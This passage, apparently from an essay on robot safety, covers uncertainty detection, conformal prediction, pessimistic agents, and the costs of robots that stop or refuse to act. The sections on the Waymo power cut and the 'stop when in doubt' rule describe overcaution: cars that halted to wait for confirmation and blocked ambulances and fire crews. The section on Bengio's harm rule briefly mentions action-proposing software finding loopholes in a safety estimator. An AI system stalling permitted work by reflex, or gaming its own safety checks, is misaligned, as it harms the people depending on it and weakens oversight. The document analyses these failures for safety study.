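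Low disagreement is weaker evidence than high disagreement, because models with the same training data can share a mistake. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in *Robots That Ask For Help*, where they used a language model to choose a robot's next step. They asked the model the same question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and counted the answers. In some cases the model never picked the right option, so the method gave that option a probability of zero. The method also took 20 times as much computation as asking once.

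### Detecting unfamiliar input

Other detectors compare the robot's sensor readings with the training data. For example, engineers can train a network to compress camera images and then reconstruct them. The network learns to do this well for the kinds of image it has seen often, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unfamiliar. Another method estimates how many training examples are close to the new reading.

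A detector that flags unfamiliar input can flag harmless objects and miss real hazards. It might flag a trolley in a new colour, although the robot could pass it without trouble. It might also fail to flag a patient under an ordinary hospital blanket, because the image closely resembles familiar images of laundry bags.

A detector can also fail if it checks only whether the predicted state looks familiar, because a world model can turn an unfamiliar action into a familiar-looking result. The car that jumped out of the forbidden area, for example, ended up somewhere ordinary. Seo and colleagues point out this problem and therefore measure disagreement about the whole step, from the current state and action to the next state.

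*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes that the robot compare the state its model predicted with the state it infers from the next observation. If the errors grow, the filter allows for a wider range of possible errors, which makes the robot more cautious. This could help the delivery robot on a wet floor, because a small slip early in a journey would make it leave more room later. It would help much less with the shape under the blanket, because the robot might injure a patient before it had any evidence that its prediction was wrong.

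All these detectors need a threshold above which they flag a situation as unfamiliar. If engineers set it too low, the robot flags ordinary corridors, and if they set it too high, the robot misses real surprises. Seo and colleagues chose their threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that many recent robot systems use.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to turn its answer into a set of plausible answers. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to list what an object might be, and wants the list to include the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time. Staff collect 99 examples from the corridors and label each one correctly. These are the calibration cases. For each case, they calculate a score

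κ = 1 − (the probability the network gave to the correct answer)

A high score means that the network did badly. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and take as their threshold q the score in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

where N is the number of cases, ε is the error target and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The threshold is therefore the 95th smallest score.

Suppose that score is 0.9. From then on, the robot lists every answer that the network gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the network gives 0.85 to laundry, 0.12 to a person and 0.03 to equipment, the list contains laundry and a person. Since the list has more than one entry, the robot calls a porter. If only laundry had reached 0.1, the robot would have gone ahead.

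This works because the new object's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the object comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. The score therefore has a 95 per cent chance of landing in the first 95 places, and whenever it does, the list includes the right answer. The network doesn't have to be accurate, because a bad network gets high scores in calibration, which raise the threshold and produce longer lists.

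### What the guarantee leaves out

The 95 per cent is an average over all cases, and the errors may be concentrated in the cases that matter most. Suppose the robot meets 10,000 objects, of which 100 are people on the floor. Its list could omit "person" for all 100 and still contain the right answer 99 per cent of the time. The hospital could calibrate separately on people lying on the floor, but it would need enough examples of them.

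It is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. The hospital has only one set of 99, which may be unrepresentative by chance. For about one such set in 100, the true success rate would be below 89 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter error target so that they could be 99 per cent confident of reaching the success rate they wanted.

Strict error targets need far more data. With 99 cases and a target of 0.5 per cent, the formula uses the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to list every possible answer every time. To avoid this, N must be at least 1/ε − 1. For an error target of one in 100,000, the hospital would need 99,999 labelled cases, which would take about 1,000 days to collect at 100 encounters a day. The 3/n rule for clean safety records leads to similarly large numbers.

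The most serious limitation is that new cases must come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the hospital changes its blankets or sends the robot to the children's ward, the old scores may be a poor guide to the new errors. This is called distribution shift. A situation that nobody considered is an extreme form of it, so the guarantee fails in the very situations the second condition is meant to cover.

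Seo and colleagues could not calibrate their detector on unfamiliar situations, because no labelled examples of them exist. Their guarantee is that the detector will accept at least a chosen share of familiar steps. It does not cover the share of unfamiliar steps that the detector will catch.

### Robots that ask for help

Even with these limits, conformal prediction can help with everyday uncertainty, such as an ambiguous instruction. Ren and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a system called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, a fifth option covers anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction then removes the implausible options. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a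 person to choose.

In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole sequence as one calibration case and scored it by its worst step.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. The target success rate was 75 per cent. Over 50 trials, the system chose the right plan 76 per cent of the time and completed the task 74 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92 per cent of the trials. A simpler method, which added options to the list until their probabilities reached a fixed total, did about as well and asked for help in every trial.

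In an office kitchen, a wheeled robot with an arm had to meet an 85 per cent target. It asked for help in 67 per cent of cases, against 81 per cent for the simpler method. It chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed the task only 76 per cent of the time, so in about one case in nine it failed to carry out the right plan. KnowNo's guarantee does not cover such failures. It also holds only if the language model receives a correct description of the scene and the person gives the right answer.

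Ren and colleagues also tried the kitchen task, without the physical robot, on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that tended to favour the last two options whatever they contained. The system still reached its target because conformal prediction compensated for the poor model by making the system ask for help in 86 per cent of cases.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removes one of KnowNo's main assumptions, that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot arm generates ten possible movements. A world model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results. Another model compares these descriptions with the instruction and assigns a probability to each movement and to the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction then uses the probabilities to decide which options to put on a list. If the list contains one movement, the robot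 performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the controls and correct it.

The last option matters when none of the ten movements is good. For example, one instruction was to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, an ordinary checker tends to approve one of them even though the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues had the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the movements separately for each. Simply telling the model to reason step by step worked badly, and with some versions of that method the robot asked a question nearly every time.

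They calibrated the system on 80 cases, half with ambiguous instructions, so that its lists would contain the right answers at least 85 per cent of the time. This target makes the threshold the 69th smallest of the 80 calibration scores. The lists met the target on 40 test cases per task. For ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated checker, which is only three more successes in the 20 ambiguous trials per task.

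The systems differed more clearly in how much human effort they needed. Yuan and colleagues measured the share of each task's steps in which a person had to intervene, counting each question as one step. They compared their system with one in which a person watched and intervened at will, and with another that called for help when several models disagreed.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | Person watching | Disagreement among models |
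|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Disagreement between models did worst partly because it can be harmless. There are several good ways to grasp a cup, and models that select different ones may all succeed. Checking whether the predicted results match the instruction is more useful.

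Other researchers are applying the approach to more kinds of decision. *CPNav* (2026) uses it for each movement of a robot searching an unfamiliar building for an object, whereas earlier navigation systems used uncertainty mainly to decide when to stop searching. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), one version of the robot grasps or removes an object if it is clear which one the person means, and otherwise asks.

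These are good results for robots that might misunderstand a request or lack a skill, but they are much weaker evidence about surprises. Yuan and colleagues drew their test cases from the same distribution as their calibration cases, so the experiments could not show how the system would respond to a kind of situation missing from both. An 85 per cent target is also far too low for decisions that might injure someone.

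### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose engineers built a detector that catches 99 per cent of novel situations and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Suppose also that one situation in 10,000 is novel.

Out of a million situations, 100 are novel, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 are ordinary, and 1 per cent of these produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

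99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1/102

A delivery robot with 100 encounters a day would raise about one alarm a day, and a porter would respond to roughly 101 false alarms for every real one. The detector is very accurate by usual standards, but novel situations are so rare that a small error rate on ordinary ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

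A second detector could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If the robot called a porter only when both raised an alarm, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01 per cent and the pair would catch 98 per cent of novel situations. About half the alarms would be correct. But two networks trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes. A camera and a heat sensor would be a better pair, since a new colour of trolley might confuse the camera but wouldn't affect the heat sensor.

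Whether false alarms matter depends on what the robot does in response. Slowing down to look again does little harm, but stopping on a motorway may be dangerous.

The calculation also assumes that the detector catches 99 per cent of novel situations, which would be very difficult to establish. By the 3/n rule, the detector would have to catch about 300 in a row before engineers could conclude that it misses fewer than 1 per cent. At one novel situation in 10,000 and 100 encounters a day, the robot would need about 82 years to meet 300 of them. Engineers could stage unusual scenes instead, but they could stage only situations that somebody had thought of.

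### Rice's theorem

Some limits on prediction, including one from the theory of computation, would remain however good the detectors became. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

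To simplify the argument, suppose a checker could determine, for any robot program, whether it will ever send the command "push". Any program P that doesn't send this command can be extended to send "push" after it finishes. The extended program sends "push" if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine, for any program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

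Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that can correctly vet every possible robot program. Engineers can still prove things about some robots, because they choose which program to write. The monitor that brakes when a person is within 2.4 metres only reads a distance, compares it with a number and applies the brakes. If its sensor can report 4,096 different distances, an engineer can check the monitor's response to every one.

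Engineers can also ask easier questions. To find out whether a program will send "push" within its first million steps on a given input, they can run it for a million steps. They can also use a checker that sometimes gives no answer, and reject every program it can't decide. They would reject some safe programs but never approve an unsafe one. The proofs about filters and simple controllers are possible because engineers limit which properties they try to prove and which machines they try to prove them about.

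The hospital's other difficulty is the world outside the program, which Rice's theorem does not cover. Even a perfect checker could establish only that the robot will push when its camera produces a certain image, not whether there is a patient under the blanket.

### Sensitivity to initial conditions

Chaos limits prediction in a different way, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at d₀ and grows at the rate λ, it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after a time

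T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/d₀)

For the roaming Pioneer robot described earlier, λ was about 0.3 per second. If its position is initially uncertain by one centimetre and a forecast is useful only while the error is below half a metre, the forecast stays useful for about 13 seconds. Sensors ten times as accurate would extend this to about 21 seconds. Each further tenfold improvement would add only 7.7 seconds, so better sensors soon stop being worth the money.

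This kind of unpredictability is comparatively easy for a robot to recognise, because engineers can measure λ in advance and program the robot to treat any forecast beyond T as unreliable. It also has little effect on short forecasts. The delivery robot needs less than a second to stop, and in one second an error of one centimetre would grow to about 1.3 centimetres at the same rate. By then the robot will have measured its position again many times.

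### An agent that assumes the worst

Engineers know about problems like chaos and faulty sensors, but Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, looked for a way to avoid disasters that nobody had described in advance. They designed an idealised agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a program already known to be safe.

The agent starts with many models of how the world works, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. Before acting, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. The closer β is to 1, the more pessimistic the agent is.

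Suppose the delivery robot worked this way and had three models of the corridor. The shape is laundry in the first (probability 0.90), equipment in the second (0.07) and a person in the third (0.03). If β is 0.95, the first two models are enough, and the robot may push. If β is 0.98, the robot has to include the third model as well. The worst case of pushing is then an injury, so the robot chooses something else or calls its mentor.

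To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do, and defers if that estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin. It also defers if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent respects this precedent throughout its life is at least

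1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true model of the world, and c times w is the probability it initially gave to a copy of that model that is identical until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the agent can never rule out the copy while it keeps the true model. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that would cause E has a worst case of zero, even if nobody has told the agent what E is or that it is bad.

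This is an answer to the problem of unknown dangers, but it depends on demanding assumptions. The agent's models of the world must include the true one, and its models of the mentor must include the way the mentor actually behaves. A computer program must be able to check, within set limits on time and memory, whether E has happened. The mentor may still cause E, so the guarantee depends on the mentor's judgement. For example, the robot may hand the decision to a porter who would also push the shape aside without looking.

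The required pessimism can be extreme. If w and c are both 0.01, the agent needs a β of 0.999999 for a 99 per cent guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make many decisions first, which should raise the probability of the true model. The agent consults its mentor less and less, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. But their proof does not show when this will happen, and the calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

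The guarantee also covers harmless events. A robot that had never entered the children's ward could be so pessimistic about going there that it left the first visit to its mentor. That might be sensible in a hospital, but a rescue robot in a collapsed building would almost constantly be doing something for the first time.

Bengio and colleagues tested a related rule in a game small enough for a computer to calculate all the probabilities. The player has ten actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. If a reward is too high, the game explodes and ends. The rule rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a threshold. This is the δ rule with p̂ replaced by the highest probability of harm from any of those plausible theories.

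Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves at each setting. When the rule considered many theories, it rejected almost every action, so the player seldom died but earned little. When it considered only the most probable theories, it rejected few actions and the player often died. At settings in between, it did roughly as well as a simpler rule that averaged the theories' predictions. This result is modest, given that the true theory was always among the candidates. A physical robot would have to estimate the probabilities with a learned network, and they warn that the software proposing the actions might find loopholes in the network's estimates.

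When the rule rejected every action, the game ended. But a robot that rejects every action is still in the corridor, or in the middle lane of a motorway, and staying there also has consequences.

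## What it costs when a robot stops or refuses to act

A rule against unpredictable decisions is only as good as the robot's fallback action, which is what the robot does when the rule forbids the action it has chosen. For a robot in the air, on two legs or in a lane of traffic, the fallback can be more dangerous than carrying on. Advocates of such rules often assume that a robot in doubt can stop, pull over or call somebody without causing harm, which is nearly true in the hospital corridor.

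### Robots that can switch off and robots that cannot

An industrial arm comes closest to having a harmless fallback. Its base is bolted to the floor, and on most modern arms, brakes clamp the joints when the power fails, so the arm stays roughly where it was. But a sudden power cut can make a gripper drop whatever it is holding, so many arms first brake under motor control and cut the power only once they are still. If an arm has pinned somebody against a bench, its brakes will also keep them pinned there.

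A drone falls if it switches off in flight. Ignoring air resistance, a 1.5 kg drone dropped from 50 metres hits the ground at about 31 metres per second with some 740 joules of energy, more than the 80 kg humanoid described earlier releases when it topples. The drone therefore has to keep flying while it selects its next action. It can hover for a few minutes, until the battery runs down. Flying home requires a clear route and an accurate position. Landing on the spot may mean landing on a road. Each option is another decision whose outcome the drone must predict, when it has just detected that its predictions are unreliable.

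### Humanoids that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot needs power just to stand. Suppose we treat it as a stiff pole that pivots at the ankles, with its centre of mass at height l. If nothing corrects a small lean, the lean soon grows roughly in proportion to

e^(t·√(g/l))

where t is the time in seconds and g is 9.8 m/s². With l at one metre, the lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so a robot that is leaning by five degrees when its motors lose power reaches the floor in a little over a second.

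Cutting a humanoid robot's power to stop it might drop it on someone nearby, and some humanoids now weigh about 90 kg. Mint describes two recent mishaps in which bystanders would have wanted the robot to stop at once: one humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Humanoid makers told Mint in mid-2026 that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but that is only mildly reassuring because few humanoids work close to people yet.

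Neura's controlled collapse works only if enough of the robot still functions after a failure. Wheeled bases avoid this problem, but they can't handle stairs or rough ground.

A dynamically stable robot has to keep balancing, so it falls if its power is cut, whereas a statically stable robot stays upright. ISO 25785-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) expects to publish in 2028, will cover dynamically stable industrial mobile robots, including four-legged ones and machines that balance on wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade body A3, told ZDNet Korea that the committee defined the standard's scope by stability because the industry could not agree on what counts as a humanoid.

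ISO approved the project in May 2025 and gave it 36 months, which Franklin calls fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The standard will not be law, but customers and regulators can refuse robots that lack certification. A humanoid sold for home use may fall outside it, because the title refers to industrial robots and ISO has a separate standard for service robots.

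### The Cruise car that pulled over

A car can at least stand still without falling over. Engineers call its stable stop a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it.

He writes about a crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. An empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light while a pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.

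About 0.05 seconds later the car moved off again and dragged her 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph, until her body made a wheel slip so badly that the software detected a fault and stopped the car. Without that fault, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The second movement was the fallback action. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it stationary, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and pulled over. Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped the door, but extremely dangerous when a person is under the wheels. The fallback relied on the same perception that had already failed. The software had lost track of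 the pedestrian and never recognised her legs, although they were visible to a side camera.

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise might have programmed such a quick departure because residents and emergency crews had complained for months about its cars blocking the road. This is a guess, since the investigators reported no reason beyond the wish to reach a minimal risk condition. If it is right, pressure to reduce the disruption from one fallback, stopping in the lane, made another more dangerous.

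A short wait would have helped, because Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman thinks the software should have needed the staff's permission to move the car, and that no car should move after a crash until the position of every vulnerable person is known, including anyone who may be underneath.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the car would have stayed where it was with the update. The update addresses this crash and probably some similar ones. Less than a year later, the company had to correct a different kind of caution. According to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which raises the risk of a crash.

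### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars caused trouble in San Francisco in December 2025 by waiting. On the 20th, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark across the affected districts.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat them as four-way stops, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. But a car might also request confirmation of its choice from a remote worker. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for a reply in streets that were already jammed.

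The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the basic rule often worked, but there were still many failures. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, cites figures that Waymo gave state regulators. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the outage area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on. The others had to be retrieved manually, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

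One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach a fire. A third kept more engines from getting in to the burning substation until the crew moved it. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

The city admits that its records can't cleanly separate the cars' effect from that of the power cut, which would have jammed the streets anyway. It also believes that many incidents went unrecorded because staff had more urgent things to do.

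Waymo began sending some cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power, but it didn't suspend its service until 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters reached the substation. The city received the most complaints between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Cars remain on the streets after a service ends, because each one still has to find somewhere to park or wait for someone to collect it. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

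Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In March 2026 it told city supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the company's representative could not commit to linking the cars' software to the city's "avoid the area" notices. Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has per car, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the next emergency would go better.

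The main change to the software makes the cars less cautious. This seems reasonable if most of the questions were unnecessary, as thousands of successful crossings suggest. But a wrong decision at a dark junction can injure someone, and Waymo has accepted some of that risk to shorten delays but gives no estimate of how much.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when a robot should stop. Let q be the chance that an alarm is justified, H the harm that follows if the robot ignores a justified alarm, and C the cost of one stop. Suppose that stopping after a justified alarm always averts the harm. The robot pays C at every alarm and averts H only at the justified ones, so stopping is worthwhile on average if

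q · H > C

For the imaginary detector of novel situations discussed earlier, only one alarm in 102 was justified. With q = 1/102, the condition becomes

H > 102 · C

If a robot vacuum cleaner stops, somebody has to walk over and restart it, which takes perhaps a minute. Stopping is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 102 minutes of trouble. Pulling a sock out of the brushes takes five minutes, so the robot should keep going when it might hit a sock. Cleaning a carpet after the robot has driven through dog feces could easily take longer than 102 minutes, so it should stop when it might hit those.

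Each time the delivery robot stops, it takes up about five minutes of a porter's time, so 102 stops take eight and a half hours, or roughly one shift. A broken hip can leave a frail patient in pain and disabled for months. Stopping would still be right if only one alarm in 1,000 were justified, even though porters would spend about 83 hours for each injury averted. The answer could change if the robot were carrying blood to an operating theatre, where a five-minute delay might do as much harm as a broken hip.

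On a motorway, a stop can itself cause a crash. Suppose a fraction s of stops in a live lane causes a crash as bad as the one the car is trying to avoid. The cost of a stop is then at least s · H, and the condition becomes q · H > s · H, or

q > s

Stopping prevents one crash in every 102 stops, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than one stop in 102 causes an equally bad crash. This holds however terrible the harm, because H cancels out. If one stop in 50 caused such a crash, 5,100 stops would prevent 50 crashes and cause 102.

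A car usually has other options, such as slowing down or leaving at the next exit. If an option prevents a fraction e of the harm, its average benefit is q · e · H − C, and the car should choose the option with the largest average benefit. Suppose slowing down prevents half the crashes and causes one crash in every 1,000 attempts. Over 5,100 alarms, it would prevent 25 crashes and cause about five, which is better than ignoring the alarm and much better than stopping. These figures are invented, but they show why "stop when in doubt" is a poor rule for a fast road.

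The cost of a stop also depends on how many other robots have stopped. One Waymo car hesitating at a junction delays other drivers by a minute or two, but hundreds hesitating at once can keep ambulances out of a district. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently. If each car had calculated C without counting the other stopped cars, each would have set it too low.

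### Handing the decision to a person

The delivery robot can often avoid these problems by calling a person. This works less well when a robot needs an answer quickly or when many robots need one at the same time.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's American remote assistance centres and 250 for those abroad. The worker then has to look at the scene and decide, and the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey. At 65 mph, a car travels about seven metres in 250 milliseconds and 290 metres in ten seconds. A remote worker can therefore suggest a way round a closed street but cannot decide in time whether to brake for a child. Waymo agrees, and says its cars handle collision avoidance themselves.

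The number of workers who are busy at any moment is on average

N · r · h

where N is the number of robots, r the number of requests each makes per minute, and h the minutes needed to answer one. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose 800 cars each ask a question every ten minutes, and each answer takes half a minute. That keeps 40 people busy, and 70 can cope.

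Now suppose the traffic lights fail and each car has a new question after every two minutes of driving. Answering without delay would take 200 people. The 70 on duty can answer 140 questions a minute between them, so each car gets an answer only once every 5.7 minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for the other 3.7. A company could employ 200 people all year to be ready for such a day, but it has a strong financial reason not to, because most of them would usually have nothing to do.

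I invented the request rates because the companies keep the real ones secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

People also give wrong answers. Markey's office describes a federal investigation, published in March 2026, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car acted on that information, although the companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice.

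The connection may also fail. Smith points out that if a power cut took down the mobile networks, cars that depended on remote advice could not get any. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told Markey that if no remote worker responds, the vehicle makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over if they lose contact. So the last resort is a manoeuvre that the vehicle carries out alone, as the Cruise car did. Waymo also writes in its letter that its cars pull over after a collision with or without human confirmation. It mentions no exception there for a pedestrian who may be trapped, though the software may well contain one.

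Even someone who answers promptly may be unable to move the robot. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. For a robot stuck without a connection, Marron and colleagues suggest a printed sticker that shows passers-by who owns it.

A robot that stops and calls for help needs someone to respond, but people often use robots because nobody is available to do the job. A hospital may buy a delivery robot because it is short of porters, and every call for help uses some of the staff time the robot was meant to save. One call a day is tolerable, but a robot that needed help on every trip would not be worth using. In a mine or a collapsed building, nobody can safely walk over to look, and rubble may block the radio signal.

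### Whether the robot was in the wrong place

People who favour restriction can reply that these problems show only that the robot is in the wrong place, and that a robot that cannot stop safely on a motorway should not be there. Before buying a delivery robot, a hospital could test whether it can stop safely in the building by switching it off at random points along its route. A cautious robot would suit the building if the stops merely annoyed a few people, but if the robot blocked the way to the operating theatre, the hospital would need a different route or no robot.

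This is a good reply for robotaxis, because human drivers can do the same work. Koopman argues that Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early. A driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and drivers would probably have reduced the mass strandings too. Both San Francisco cases were also foreseeable. Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that one vehicle may throw a pedestrian into another's lane, though Cruise staff called the collision an "insane hypothetical". Smith describes the conditions during the power cut as unusual but foreseeable, and the city has been preparing for another major earthquake for years.

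But a place can be suitable one week and unsuitable the next. The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A permit that specified only the streets would have allowed the same driving on both days. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, and to make companies test those plans with the city's emergency services. This would restrict robotaxis without banning them, and apply the foreseeability test to stopping as well as driving.

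The reply is weakest where keeping the robot out also leads to deaths. That may be true of a search robot at a collapsed building, or of robotaxis if they crash less often than human drivers.

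## Whether robots should keep learning after they are put into service

A robot that learned from its false alarms would stop less often. Suppose the hospital buys a new kind of linen trolley, and the delivery robot calls a porter the first time it meets one. If the porter's answer changed the robot's software, the robot could pass the next trolley without help. But the hospital tested the robot before that change, and each further change makes those tests slightly less reliable as a guide to how the robot will behave.

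How much worse depends on what changes, and engineers use the word "adaptation" for three quite different things.

### Three things called adaptation

A fixed controller can respond to new conditions without changing its rules. When the delivery robot detects a wet floor and slows down, it applies a rule it had when it left the factory. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls a trained model "static" if it does not continue to learn in use. Such a model is deterministic, so last year's test results still apply to it.

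Some fixed controllers have a memory. Suppose a robot records whether each of its last six stops was a short, medium or long slide, and chooses its speed accordingly. The same camera image can then lead to different speeds on different days, even though the robot's rules have not changed. Engineers would have to test each image with all 3⁶ = 729 possible histories. They could do that, but they could not test every possible history for a robot that remembered hours of video.

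In a fleet update, engineers change the rules, test the new version, and install it on many robots, as Cruise did after the dragging accident. Each robot's rules stay the same between updates. It is hard to know what to test. Engineers can often trace which functions a changed line affects in an ordinary program, but *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that they cannot trace the effects of retraining in such detail. Teaching a network about the new trolley may also change how it classifies blankets, so engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as add new ones.

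A robot that keeps learning after deployment changes its decision rules while it works. Unless the designers build in a check, the robot first tests a new rule by using it on a patient. The robots in a fleet also develop different rules. A hundred robots with identical software, each meeting 100 obstacles a day, could together collect in a month the 300,000 contact-free encounters needed to show a contact rate below one in 100,000. If each robot learned separately, nobody could pool their records, and a robot's rules would change many times before it had built a long enough record of its own.

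### What adaptation can achieve

Adaptation is most valuable when a robot breaks in a place where nobody can repair it. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes a six-legged robot that found new ways to walk after damage to its legs. Before the damage, a computer searched through simulated gaits and stored thousands of them with a predicted speed for each. The damaged robot tried a promising gait, measured its real speed, and revised its predictions for similar gaits.

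In simplified form, after one trial of gait y, the new prediction for another gait x is

new(x) = old(x) + k(x, y) · (measured(y) − old(y))

where k runs from 0 for unrelated gaits to 1 for identical ones. To take some invented figures, suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.28 for B and 0.22 for C. The robot tries A and manages only 0.05, because A relies on the broken leg. B uses that leg in much the same way, so k is 0.8 and its prediction falls by 0.20 to 0.08. C hardly uses the leg, so k is 0.1 and its prediction falls only to about 0.20. The robot tries C next and does not waste a trial on B.

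The same method let a damaged robot arm find a way to compensate in under two minutes, with fewer than ten trials. Nobody could have predicted which behaviour either robot would choose, but every candidate was already in the map, where designers could have looked for dangerous ones. However, *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) notes that such maps need extensive computation for each type of robot, and according to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), search methods of this kind often rely on the damaged robot still resembling its simulation.

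In 2021, Ashish Kumar and colleagues published a faster method called rapid motor adaptation. They trained a walking controller for a four-legged robot in simulation, along with a second network that estimates changes in conditions such as friction and load from the robot's recent movements. Neither network learns further on the real robot. The controller receives a new estimate and changes the robot's steps within a fraction of a second.

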